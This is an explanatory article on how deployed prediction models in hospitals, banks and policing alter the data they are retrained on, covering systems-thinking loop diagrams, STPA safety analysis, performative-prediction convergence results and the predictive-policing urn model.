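# Feedback loops in deployed AI: how automated decisions change the data and practices they depend on

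## What a feedback loop around an AI system is

A feedback loop is a chain of cause and effect in which a system's output alters its later input. Many AI systems in hospitals and banks are part of one. The software predicts something about a person, an employee acts on the prediction, and the action changes what happens next. The organisation records the result and later uses those records to judge the software and build its next version. Most of the systems discussed here are prediction models, programs that take facts about a case, such as a patient's blood pressure or a borrower's income, and return the probability that some event will follow.

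### One cycle in a hospital

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an alert for septic shock, the collapse in blood pressure that can follow a severe infection. Ward staff record the vital signs and test results of patients with sepsis, and note whose blood pressure later fell dangerously low. Developers train a model on those records, adjusting its internal numbers until its probabilities fit the recorded outcomes as closely as they can. After the hospital starts using the model, it returns a high probability that a new patient will have low blood pressure within six hours. A doctor sees the score and immediately gives fluids and hydrocortisone, a steroid. The patient's blood pressure holds, and the hospital's database gains a record of a patient who had all the warning signs but never went into shock.

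With enough such patients, a routine check will make the model appear to overestimate risk, because it gave them high risks and few of them got worse. Balcarcel and colleagues conclude that the models paired with the most successful treatments may show the lowest accuracy once they are in use.

The developers will eventually retrain the model (fit it again on newer data) because patients and medical practice change. *MLHOps* (2023), a guide to running machine learning in healthcare, cites better detection of collapsed lungs after retraining, but warns that updates can also make a model worse. In the sepsis case, the newer data contain the effects of the alert, so the retrained model returns a lower risk for the same warning signs.

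That lower number accurately estimates the danger when a model is already prompting treatment, because it comes from a model fitted to data from after the launch, as *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) explains. But doctors read a risk score as the danger a patient would face under ordinary care, with no model. A doctor who sees the lower number and decides to wait would be relying on a risk that was low only because earlier doctors treated their patients without waiting.

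### Stocks, flows, delays and two kinds of loop

Systems thinking, the study of how connected parts produce behaviour over time, describes cycles like this one in terms of stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and a flow is the rate at which something adds to it or takes away from it. A hospital's store of patient records is a stock, and the new records that arrive each week are a flow into it. Doctors' skill at spotting shock without an alert is also a stock, which grows with practice and declines with disuse.

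Stocks of data can dilute or concentrate a model's influence on its own training data. Suppose a hospital has five years of records from before the alert and one year from after it. If the developers retrain on everything, a sixth of the data carries the alert's effects. If they use only the latest twelve months, all of it does. The choice of data window, which can seem routine, largely determines how quickly the alert's effects feed back into the model.

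A delay is the time between a change and its return as new input. A bank, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower its model approved will repay. Some delay is unavoidable, so feedback can only correct what happens next. Donella Meadows illustrates this in *Thinking in Systems* (2009) with a thermostat set to 18°C. The room settles slightly below 18°C because heat keeps leaking out while the furnace responds to the heat already lost.

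A balancing loop counteracts a change. With the sepsis alert, for example, high predicted risk leads to treatment, treatment prevents shock, and the lower shock rate reduces the predicted risk at the next retraining. The alert's prediction is also self-defeating, meaning that the predicted outcome becomes less likely because people act on the prediction.

A reinforcing loop amplifies a change. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In their hypothetical case, developers train a model on records from 2015 to 2020, and it predicts a 9 percent chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant. The hospital withholds ECMO when the predicted chance is below 10 percent. Over the next five years, such patients go without the machine and die, and the model retrained on their records predicts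 a zero percent chance of survival. The prediction is self-fulfilling because acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely.

Many papers, including Balcarcel and colleagues', call reinforcing loops "positive" and balancing loops "negative". These labels can be confusing, since the "positive" loop here is the one in which patients die. The Open Group's *Systems Thinking and Feedback* notes that specialists prefer "reinforcing" for that reason.

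Real systems usually contain several loops, and the strongest one governs the result. Meadows's example is world population, which in 2007 had roughly 21 births and 9 deaths a year per 1,000 people. The reinforcing loop of births dominated, so the population grew. With 30 deaths per 1,000, the same two loops would have made it shrink. A sepsis alert could also have opposing effects. Prompt treatment would reduce recorded shock, while closer watching of flagged patients may increase it by catching brief drops in blood pressure that nobody would otherwise have written down. A diagram of the loops can't show which effect is larger, so someone has to measure them.

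### Where the ideas come from

Engineers used feedback in steam-engine governors and household thermostats long before anyone made a general theory of it. The theory came out of the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Wiener observed in *Cybernetics* (1948) that a pilot flies fairly straight until the first shell bursts and then probably starts to zigzag. So it has been difficult to predict people who react to how the prediction is used since at least the beginning of the field.

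The predictor was not a success, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a current state and an intended one. In 1943 Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth extended that account from machines to animals and people. Wiener later named the field cybernetics, from the Greek for steersman, and used a ship's steering engine to show how feedback can fail. If the correction is too abrupt and too late, the rudder overshoots, the next correction overshoots further the other way, and the mechanism swings until it breaks down.

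Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a similar swing at General Electric. Managers there could not understand why their appliance plants ran three or four shifts in some years and laid off half the staff a few years later. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, Forrester recalls tracking inventories, employees and orders in a notebook, applying the company's hiring and inventory rules week by week. Employment could swing even when incoming orders stayed constant, so the swings could occur without a business cycle. Forrester's method became system dynamics, the modelling of stocks, flows and feedback over time. The System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics* calls *Industrial Dynamics* (1961) the field's first book. Meadows, who came out of the same school, later explained its ideas for general readers.

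The General Electric story is especially relevant to AI because the managers were looking outside the firm for the cause of a pattern that their own rules could produce.

### How people judge a model

Research on prediction models commonly uses two measures, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases with the outcome above cases without it. Researchers usually report it as the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who went into shock a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model gives a thousand patients a 10 percent risk and about a hundred of them go into shock, it is well calibrated at that level.

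A model can have a good AUC and poor calibration, or the reverse. For example, halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model doesn't change the ranking, so the AUC stays the same, but the predictions are then half what they should be.

Acting on a model's predictions can worsen its measured calibration and AUC. In an invented example, a model gives 100 patients a 40 percent risk of shock and another 900 a 5 percent risk. Suppose these risks are exactly right if there is no alert. Then 40 of the high-risk patients and 45 of the others would go into shock, and the AUC would be about 0.70. If doctors treat the high-risk patients early and halve their risk, only 20 of them go into shock, so treatment prevents 20 cases. The model hasn't changed, but its calibration looks poor because it predicted 40 cases in that group, and its AUC falls to about 0.61 because the two groups now differ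 less.

Next the developers retrain on that year alone, and the new model estimates the high-risk group's risk of shock at 20 percent. If the hospital sends alerts only above 30 percent, the alerts stop. If the early treatment stops too, 40 patients go into shock the following year, the next retraining raises the estimate back to 40 percent, and the alerts resume. The estimate swings back and forth like Wiener's rudder, without any outside event to start it. On real wards the swing would probably be smaller, because doctors also use their own judgement and developers often keep older data.

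### Changed outcomes, missing outcomes and outside drift

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relation between its inputs and the outcome. Using the model can itself cause drift in two ways, which should be treated separately.

A decision can change the outcome itself. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a bank whose model marks an applicant as likely to default. The bank lends at a higher interest rate to cover the risk, the repayments become harder to meet, and the borrower defaults. Computer scientists call it performative prediction when deploying a model changes the data it is meant to predict. The record of the default is accurate, but it doesn't show that the same borrower might have repaid at the ordinary rate.

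A decision can also determine which outcomes are recorded. If the bank turns the applicant down, there is no loan and so no record of repayment or default. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for data in which outcomes are recorded only for cases that received a certain decision. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pattern in hiring software, which gets evidence only about the people a firm hired, and in predictive policing, which registers crime only where officers patrol. This can happen without anyone changing their behaviour. The bank could be wrong about a whole class of applicants for years without collecting the repayment data that would show the error.

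A bank that suspects its interest rates are causing defaults can compare similar borrowers who paid different rates, but it has no outcomes of its own for the applicants it refused. The ECMO example contains both problems. Withholding the machine changes whether patients live, and it also prevents the hospital from observing how transplant patients would do on the machine, so the hospital's data will not show any improvement in the machines.

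Neither effect is a loop until someone uses the records again. Pagan and colleagues hold that a changed outcome completes the loop only if it returns to the system in some form, for instance when developers use it to retrain or test the model. A bank that never updated or checked its model could still push borrowers into default, but that harm would not be a feedback loop.

Much drift is not caused by the model. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of an ageing population, which changes the mix of patients. Sensors also wear out, and hospitals replace equipment. *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario* describes how new treatments can alter the link between a patient's characteristics and the outcome. Retraining is a sensible response to an ageing population, but in the sepsis case it carries the alert's own effects into the next model.

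An AI system's effect on the data can look identical to the effect of another change. Suppose a hospital introduces a model that alerts doctors to patients at high risk of shock. Over the next year, the hospital also adopts a new sepsis protocol, and shock becomes rarer among high-risk patients. The shock rate alone cannot show how much of the fall is due to each. Separating the two effects requires knowing which patients triggered an alert and what the doctors did about it, and ideally having a comparable group treated without the model.

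### The open question

In 2018, *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* reported that feedback loops of this kind had been seen in predictive policing but not yet in healthcare. Researchers have since become much more confident that the loops exist. In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) point to two deployed public-sector systems, one that predicts which HIV patients will drop out of care and one that targets social services in Mexico. In both, staff act on the predictions, and the results of those actions enter the data for the next model. De Unánue and Sobrino consider drift an inevitable consequence.

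They may well be right, but we can't infer a loop's size from its existence. An alert that doctors mostly ignore will barely change the data, while one that determines who gets a scarce machine could change them greatly within a few years. Balcarcel and colleagues' two cases are clear, but they are constructed illustrations. Researchers still have to establish how strong these loops are in real deployments and whether the people in charge can detect them.

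## How deployments are mapped as systems

### Drawing the loops

A causal loop diagram joins variables with arrows that run from cause to effect. A plus sign on an arrow means the two variables move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) defines the signs with everything else held equal and describes the arrows as hypothesised links. An arrow therefore shows what someone believes about cause and effect, whether or not they have data to support it.

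Four arrows are enough for the sepsis alert:

- More alerts lead to more early treatment (plus).
- More early treatment leads to fewer recorded cases of shock (minus).
- Fewer recorded cases lead to a lower predicted risk at the next retraining (plus, because both fall together).
- A lower predicted risk leads to fewer alerts (plus, for the same reason).

The number of minus signs in a loop determines its type, because each one reverses the direction of a change. If the number is odd, a rise in one variable eventually leads to a fall in that same variable, and the loop is balancing. If the number is even, including zero, the rise leads to a further rise, and the loop is reinforcing. This retraining loop has one minus sign, so it is balancing.

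A skill loop may run alongside it. The more doctors rely on the alert, the less they practise spotting shock themselves (minus). Practice sustains skill (plus), and skilled doctors rely on the alert less (minus). The two minus signs make the loop reinforcing, so greater reliance leads to further reliance.

Showing both loops in one diagram suggests a danger that is easy to miss when looking at either alone. Retraining could reduce the alerts after doctors had depended on them for several years, so staff would get fewer warnings when they were least able to manage without them. Whether this would happen depends on how fast each loop runs, which the diagram doesn't show.

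### Adding numbers and a delay

A stock-and-flow model is stricter, because the modeller has to choose the stocks and assign a rate to every flow. In the retraining loop, the obvious stock is the set of records used for training, which shrinks whenever the developers discard old ones.

In the earlier hospital example, early treatment cuts shock from 40 cases to 20 among 100 high-risk patients a year. Suppose doctors treat nobody early at a predicted risk of 20 percent or below, everybody at 40 percent or above, and a proportionate share in between, such as half at 30 percent. Between those limits, the number of shock cases a year is 60 minus the predicted percentage. The developers retrain the model at the end of each year, and the new prediction is the average shock rate in the records they keep.

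| Predicted risk (percent, rounded) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year of records | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Two years of records | 40 | 30 | 25 | 33 | 31 | 28 | 30 | 31 |
| Two years of records, and a further year before the new model reaches the ward | 40 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 25 | 35 | 38 | 30 |

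The diagram and its signs are the same in all three rows. The first row repeats the earlier swing between 20 and 40 percent. With two years of records, the prediction settles near 30 percent. An extra year's delay brings back large swings. These shrink so slowly that the prediction is at 35 percent again in year 12. If the doctors' response to the score were half as steep, the swings would die out even with one year of records.

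Pagan and colleagues point out that, in feedback systems generally, a balancing loop can be unstable and a reinforcing loop can settle down if something limits its growth. They therefore put less weight on whether a loop is balancing or reinforcing than on whether the system converges, and whether it converges to a state anyone would want.

In the two-year version of the hospital example, the system settles into a state where the model predicts a 30 percent risk and 30 of 100 patients go into shock. A routine check would find the model perfectly calibrated, but only half the patients are getting early treatment. Treating all of them would prevent another ten cases a year.

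### Where a decision comes back in

The sign of a loop also doesn't show where the decision re-enters the system, and that location largely determines what anyone could do about the loop. Pagan and colleagues distinguish five places where a decision can re-enter.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up next time | People from a group that a bank often refuses stop applying |
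| Individual | The person's real circumstances | Without a loan, a shop owner can't replace a broken oven and becomes less able to repay |
| Feature | The recorded facts that the model uses as inputs | A borrower repays a loan and their credit score rises |
| Outcome | The event that the model predicts | Early treatment prevents the shock that the alert predicted |
| Machine-learning model | Which cases enter the training or test data | A bank sees repayment only from applicants it accepted |

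The individual and feature loops are easy to confuse. Suppose an alert prompts nurses to order more blood tests, and the model treats the number of tests as a sign of illness. The patient's score rises although the patient is no sicker. This is a feature loop, and better inputs could fix it. The shop owner's case is an individual loop. The data are accurate because the refusal has made the owner a worse risk, and better inputs would not change that.

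People can also react to a model deliberately. A borrower may open several credit lines to raise their credit score without becoming more able to repay, which Pagan and colleagues call an adversarial feature loop. A borrower who improves their finances to meet a published lending rule is also reacting strategically, but the loop is an individual one because their finances really change. Strategic reaction is therefore a variant of these two loops, not a sixth category.

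Pagan and colleagues checked their categories by sorting 24 papers on fairness in automated decisions. Ten concern strategic reactions, and only one concerns the outcome loop, the loop at work in the sepsis alert. So fairness researchers have apparently given little attention to a central problem in hospitals.

The researchers also simulated each loop in a system that recommends content to 1,000 users. In the sampling version, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers were more likely to belong to groups with a larger share of the platform. One group shrank from 504 members to 89 over 10,000 steps. In the feature version, the system at first underestimated one group's interest, but new observations gradually removed the error. These results follow from the rules the researchers chose, but they show that a feedback loop can correct a bias as well as create one.

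### Looking for unsafe actions and missing feedback

A loop diagram shows how a change travels, but it's a poor tool for finding the specific action that would hurt a patient. Safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for that. It grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on system safety, which treats safety as a property of the whole arrangement of people, software and rules. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, meaning system states that could lead to those losses. They then diagram who controls what, with arrows pointing down for control actions and up for feedback. For each control action, they ask how it could create a hazard, and then why that might happen.

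*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's ideas to AI. A controller, which may be a person, a program or both, needs four things: a goal with safety limits, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it works. The sepsis alert has a goal and a way to affect treatment. Observation is weaker because the hospital never sees what would have happened to treated patients without treatment. The doctors' model of the process is also wrong if they read a retrained model's score as the patient's risk under ordinary care. Dobbe quotes Leveson's view that accidents often happen when the controller's model doesn't match the process.

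Dobbe's example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The risk-scoring system used illegitimate inputs and did not represent what a false accusation would do to a household.

STPA recognises four ways for a control action to be unsafe. For the sepsis alert, they might look like this:

- No alert appears for a patient who is heading for shock, and staff take the silence as reassurance.
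- An alert appears for a patient who doesn't need treatment, and the fluids do harm.
- The alert appears after the patient's blood pressure has already fallen.
- The alerts for one group of patients stop too soon, because the developers retrained the model on patients whom earlier alerts had helped.

The last item describes the retraining loop as a nurse or patient would experience it. Missing feedback makes this loop more likely. If the database doesn't record whether a doctor saw the alert before ordering treatment, the developers can't tell prevented cases from false alarms. If ward staff have no way to tell the developers that the alerts have stopped, the first sign of trouble may be a rise in cases of shock.

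Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied this kind of analysis to a warning system for sepsis in preterm infants, then under development in the Netherlands. The losses they listed included death or injury, wasted time, damage to a physician's credibility and loss of privacy. They noticed that the software only advises physicians if hospital policy lets them ignore its alerts, but in effect controls them if the policy requires them to follow the alerts.

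The possible causes of harm they found include missing feedback between the people who collect the data and the people who build the model, and physicians who misunderstand the reason for an alarm. They also added that retraining, updates or wider use may change an AI system faster than its safeguards change. STPA users do not typically consider this cause because they have mostly studied systems with fixed capabilities. An audit of only the model's accuracy could miss all of these causes.

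The list is plausible, but it came mainly from a published paper on the system and a preliminary meeting with its developers, and was then checked against the literature and with experts. The system was still in development, so there was no record of incidents to compare the list with. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* describes an analysis that could draw on experience with the equipment in use, because a team of seven clinic staff began it before the clinic had treated anyone with the new equipment and continued through the first year. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether the usefulness of Leveson's approach will carry over to AI.

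### Drawing the map with the people involved

Engineers and managers often draw these maps, and they may know little about how the system affects the people subject to its decisions. Martin and colleagues describe a health-risk tool that used past spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients in the United States had spent less because they had poorer access to care, so the tool tended to miss those with complex illnesses. Someone who had struggled to see a doctor would probably have questioned the assumption that sicker people spend more.

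Martin and colleagues therefore propose community-based system dynamics, in which affected people learn to build the diagrams and simulations themselves. They think that involving African American patients would likely have prevented the error. It might have, but the paper does not test the method on an AI system.

In a related method called group model building, facilitators help a group draw a shared map. Sperber, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool*, used it at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. In 2017, the hospital introduced a score for a patient's risk of returning after discharge, with a red alert for high risk. Use of the score later declined, so the researchers held three workshops, each with five to ten clinicians, to find out why.

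The resulting map has a balancing loop driven by money. The federal government pays hospitals less if too many patients return. The penalty prompts the hospital to train staff, who then use the score. Readmissions fall, the penalty shrinks, and the hospital becomes less interested in the score. The map also has reinforcing loops, in which staff see the score helping and use it more. The clinicians thought these were weak, because readmission is fairly rare and the team that discharges a patient often doesn't see the patient come back.

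The researchers then turned the map into a simulation. Its central stock is the number of trained staff, which rises with training and falls as staff leave. They calculated the number of avoided readmissions by multiplying together the share of discharges with a red alert, the likelihood that trained staff attend to the alert, and the effectiveness of acting on it. In a favourable run, training took a month and only 1 percent of staff left each month. Readmissions fell quickly, but interest faded as the readmission rate approached the federal goal.

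When competing priorities, such as a pandemic, were stronger, fewer people were trained and more patients were readmitted. The researchers then kept those priorities but lowered the number of avoided readmissions staff needed to see before they believed the score worked, from 100 a month to 3.5. Individual staff members stayed interested after the hospital's attention had moved on, and readmissions fell below the goal.

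Among healthcare studies from 2025 and 2026, the one by Sperber and colleagues seems to come closest to testing a map, but the test is limited. Sperber and colleagues showed that their equations could produce the decline staff had described. They did not fit the model to Duke's actual readmission rates, and they left calibration and testing in other settings to later work. With so many adjustable numbers, a model built on a different explanation could probably produce a similar decline. A stronger test would use the map to predict a hospital's results in advance, which no study appears to have done.

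### What a map can get wrong

Anyone who maps a deployment as a system has to choose what to leave out. Martin and colleagues include a stock-and-flow diagram of lending in which borrowers who default pass into a "cloud", the symbol for everything outside the model, and have no further effect. This keeps the model simple, but it omits what happens next to the people with the most to lose, who may apply again with a damaged record or borrow elsewhere on worse terms.

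Dobbe recommends a system boundary wide enough to include the conditions that designers can influence. For a predictive policing system, that would include the police practices that produce the data. But Anadria, Dobbe and colleagues (2025) accept in *From Data-Driven to Purpose-Driven Artificial Intelligence* that developers have to leave out some complexity, and that leaving out the rest would defeat the system's purpose. They say that telling the two apart takes wisdom, which is probably true but gives little practical guidance to a hospital working to a deadline.

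The arrows are at least as doubtful as the boundary. The case managers at Duke said that the red alert at first showed them which patients needed more questions, but that over time they learned to recognise those patients themselves and needed it less. By their account, using the tool built skill, whereas the skill loop drawn earlier assumes that it reduces practice. If that first arrow is a plus, the loop has only one minus sign and it balances. So one sign, which anyone could have drawn without data, determines whether the map predicts a steady loss of skill or a tool that staff gradually stop needing. A few recollections from one hospital can't show which sign is right, and experiments that measure people's skill with and without AI advice are better evidence.

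Different groups may also draw different maps. *Exploring and Mapping Expert Views on the Mechanisms Contributing to Patients’ Demand* reports two sessions with Dutch experts on why patients ask for care of little value, with a separate diagram made from each. The paper describes such a diagram as the participants' combined mental models, so different participants could well produce a different one. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with STPA and suggest that several analysts, preferably from different backgrounds, compare their lists. That should catch omissions, but it won't catch a false assumption that all the analysts share.

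*Identifying leverage points to sustain community-engaged research infrastructure in academic systems* warns that system dynamics work can take a lot of time and money and end in a theoretical model that nobody can act on.

The best reply to these criticisms is to treat a map as a set of hypotheses and use it to decide what to measure. Testing the first arrow in the sepsis map, from alerts to treatment, requires the time of each alert and each treatment order. To test the arrow from recorded cases to predicted risk, the training data must mark which patients had triggered an alert. The skill loop can be tested by measuring how well doctors spot shock when the alert is off. A hospital cannot count on routinely having this data, and without a map, people might not think to collect it before the launch.

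Simulation can shorten the list. *Long-Term Risks in ML Systems* describes FairSense, a tool that simulates many possible futures for a system before deployment and identifies the few factors that most influence the result, so that developers can watch them closely. In the small sepsis model above, one such factor is how strongly doctors respond to the score. A hospital could estimate this from its records, but doctors would treat the sickest patients early even without the score, so it would be fairer to compare patients whose scores fell just above and just below the alert threshold.

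## The mathematics of retraining on data a model has influenced

In the sepsis example, whether the predictions settled or kept swinging depended on how sharply doctors' responses changed with the score and how many years of records the developers kept. Computer scientists have worked out more general conditions under which retraining settles. They have also shown that retraining can settle on a model that passes every calibration check while harming patients.

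### Two hospitals with the same final prediction

Suppose a model gives a single predicted risk of death to a group of similar patients. In a "treating" hospital, staff give more care to patients with a higher predicted risk, and the observed risk is 0.30 minus half the predicted risk. In a "withholding" hospital, staff give these patients less care, as in the ECMO example, and the observed risk is 0.10 plus half the predicted risk. Each hospital fits its first model to records from before the launch, then retrains every year on only the latest year's records.

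| Predicted risk (percent) | Launch | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating hospital | 30 | 15 | 22.5 | 18.75 | 20.6 | 20 |
| Withholding hospital | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 19.4 | 20 |

Both models end up perfectly calibrated. Each predicts that 20 patients in 100 will die, and 20 do. Without a model, 30 would have died in the treating hospital and 10 in the withholding hospital. The model therefore prevents a third of the deaths in the treating hospital and doubles them in the withholding hospital, even though the two hospitals have identical predictions and outcomes in the final year.

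In both hospitals, the observed risk is a + b × (predicted risk), where a is the risk without the model and the slope b is the change in observed risk for each unit of predicted risk. The observed risk equals the predicted risk when the prediction is a/(1 − b). Each retraining multiplies the gap between the prediction and that value by b, so a slope of 0.5 or −0.5 halves the size of the gap every year.

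At a slope of −1, the distance never shrinks. The earlier sepsis ward had this slope because its shock rate was 60 minus the predicted percentage, so when the model was retrained on one year of records, its predictions alternated between 40 and 20 forever. With a slope below −1, the swings grow until they hit some limit. If the slope is 1 and the risk without the model is above zero, the predictions climb every year until they reach 100 percent.

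We can tell the two hospitals apart by how their predictions changed before settling. Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that two retrainings are enough to recover the slope when the response is linear. At the treating hospital, the prediction fell by 0.15 and then rose by 0.075. Dividing the second change by the first gives a slope of −0.5, so the risk without the model is 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.30. The same calculation at the withholding hospital gives a slope of 0.5 and a risk of 0.10. In principle, a hospital that kept its old predictions could learn whether its model was helping without switching it off.

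In practice the estimate is fragile. Suppose better nursing cut the treating hospital's underlying risk from 0.30 to 0.27 between the two retrainings. The calculation would give a slope of −0.3 and a risk without the model of 0.24, although the true risk was 0.30 and then 0.27. With only 100 patients a year, chance would typically move the observed rate by about 4 percentage points, over half of the change that the calculation relies on. Once the predictions stop changing, the slope can no longer be calculated this way.

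### The general result

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this reasoning to models with many parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They write θ (theta) for the parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that follows from deploying that model. They judge a model by its performative risk, its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

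PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions, such as the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. The model appears twice in the formula because it makes the predictions and also affects the data. Ordinary machine learning treats the data as fixed, so the only way to lower the loss is to predict better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, point out that when the model affects the data, developers can also lower the loss by changing people's behaviour so that the outcomes become easier to predict, which they call steering.

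A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data the first one produces, so retraining returns the same model. A model's performative risk is its loss on the data it would itself produce, and a model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data never contradict them. Developers can check stability using data they already have, but to check optimality they would have to know what data every other model would have produced.

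Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The symbols mean:

- ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, the distributions they produce are at most ε × d apart. The distance between distributions is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, counting the amount of probability moved and how far it moves.
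- γ (gamma) is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. When γ is large, a small change in the data can't move the best model far.
- β (beta) is how quickly the gradient of the loss, which tells the developers which way to adjust the parameters, changes when the data or the parameters change.

Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the two hospitals, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, the absolute value of the slope. The factor is therefore 0.5, which matches the yearly halving in the table. The theorem's condition requires the slope to lie between −1 and 1. Because ε doesn't depend on the slope's sign, the guarantee covers the treating and withholding hospitals equally, so convergence is not evidence that a model is doing any good.

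Perdomo and colleagues also showed that if any one of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, which resembles an alert with a cut-off, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 when it is lower, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0. Predictions for the earlier sepsis alert with a 30 percent cut-off alternate for the same reason. The shock rate is 20 percent when the alert fires and 40 percent when it doesn't, so every possible prediction is wrong.

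Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount a related result from economics in the 1950s. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can come true if the outcome responds to it continuously, with no sudden jumps. A hard cut-off for treatment breaks that condition, but on a real ward some doctors would treat patients below the cut-off and others would wait above it, which probably smooths the jump.

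Keeping older data, as the sepsis ward did with two years of records, can help retraining converge. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proved that retraining on data from several earlier deployments converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone.

### Stable models and optimal models

For a yes-or-no outcome, the expected squared error is the squared gap between the prediction and the true risk, plus the uncertainty of the outcome, which is greatest when the risk is 50 percent and zero when it is 0 or 100 percent. In the two hospitals, a stable model has no gap, but a model with a gap can have a lower total error if its predictions make the outcome more certain.

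In the treating hospital, the optimal prediction is 27.5 percent. It prompts more treatment than the stable prediction of 20 percent, so only about 16 percent of patients die, and the squared error falls from 0.16 to about 0.15. In the withholding hospital, the optimal prediction is zero. Staff then withhold nothing, 10 percent of patients die, and the error falls to 0.10. Fewer patients die under the optimal models than under the stable ones, even though both optimal models are badly calibrated.

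That happens only because death is the less likely outcome in both hospitals, so making it rarer also makes outcomes more certain. In a sicker group at the withholding hospital, the risk of death might be 0.40 plus half the prediction. Retraining then settles at a prediction of 80 percent. The optimal model predicts 100 percent, and 90 percent of patients die, compared with 40 percent without a model. Its squared error is 0.10, against 0.16 for the stable model. Developers who minimised performative risk would therefore choose the model that led to the most deaths, because it would also make outcomes the easiest to predict.

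Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, studied this effect for a single probability that responds linearly to predictions. In a reinforcing loop, optimising for performative risk pushed both the predictions and the outcomes towards extremes. Predicting the previous average caused neither effect when they started from equilibrium and looked one round ahead. In a balancing loop, predicting the previous average produced more bias and moved the outcomes further than optimising for performative risk did. Developers therefore need to know which kind of loop they have before they can tell whether anticipating a model's influence is worse than ignoring it.

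Retraining is not a safe default either. *Performative Prediction* bounds the distance between stable and optimal models, and the bound is small when the model barely changes the data. For the two hospitals, the bound is 50 percentage points, which is too wide to be of much use. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. When ε in that example is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, the convergence theorem applies, so retraining reliably leads to the worst model.

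### When the model determines where people look

The calculations so far assume that the hospital records every patient's outcome. Police who follow a model, however, find crime mainly where it sends them, just as a lender sees repayment only from the applicants it approved. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents this with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in district A and black balls for recorded crimes in district B. Each day the police draw a ball, send their one officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of that colour.

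Suppose the two districts have the same true crime rate, but the urn starts with 6 red balls and 4 black. The officer initially goes to district A on 60 percent of days, so A supplies about 60 percent of the new records, and the data appear to confirm the original split. The same would happen with any other starting split. As in the hospital examples with a slope of 1, retraining has no tendency to move the prediction towards the truth.

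Early random draws shift the split between the districts, and the split changes less as the urn fills. Ensign and colleagues used a known theorem to show that district A's long-run share is a random draw from a Beta(6, 4) distribution, a humped curve between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.6. District B ends up with most of the patrols about a quarter of the time, and district A gets more than three-quarters of them about a sixth of the time. A longer biased record makes the error more predictable without making it smaller. For example, if the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black, the long-run share usually stays within about 5 percentage points of 60%.

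Small real differences in crime lead to extreme differences in patrols. If officers find crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, the model eventually sends all patrols to B. Even when patrols are split equally, B supplies 52 percent of the new records, so the model sends more patrols there, which raises B's share further.

The proposed fix discards records from each district in proportion to how often police visit it. With patrols split 60 to 40 between districts A and B, the police keep each crime record from A with a probability of 40 percent and each one from B with a probability of 60 percent. If 1,000 visits turn up 60 crimes in A and 40 in B, they keep about 24 records from each, so the new data correctly show equal rates. Giving records less weight the more often police patrol their district has the same effect without discarding data.

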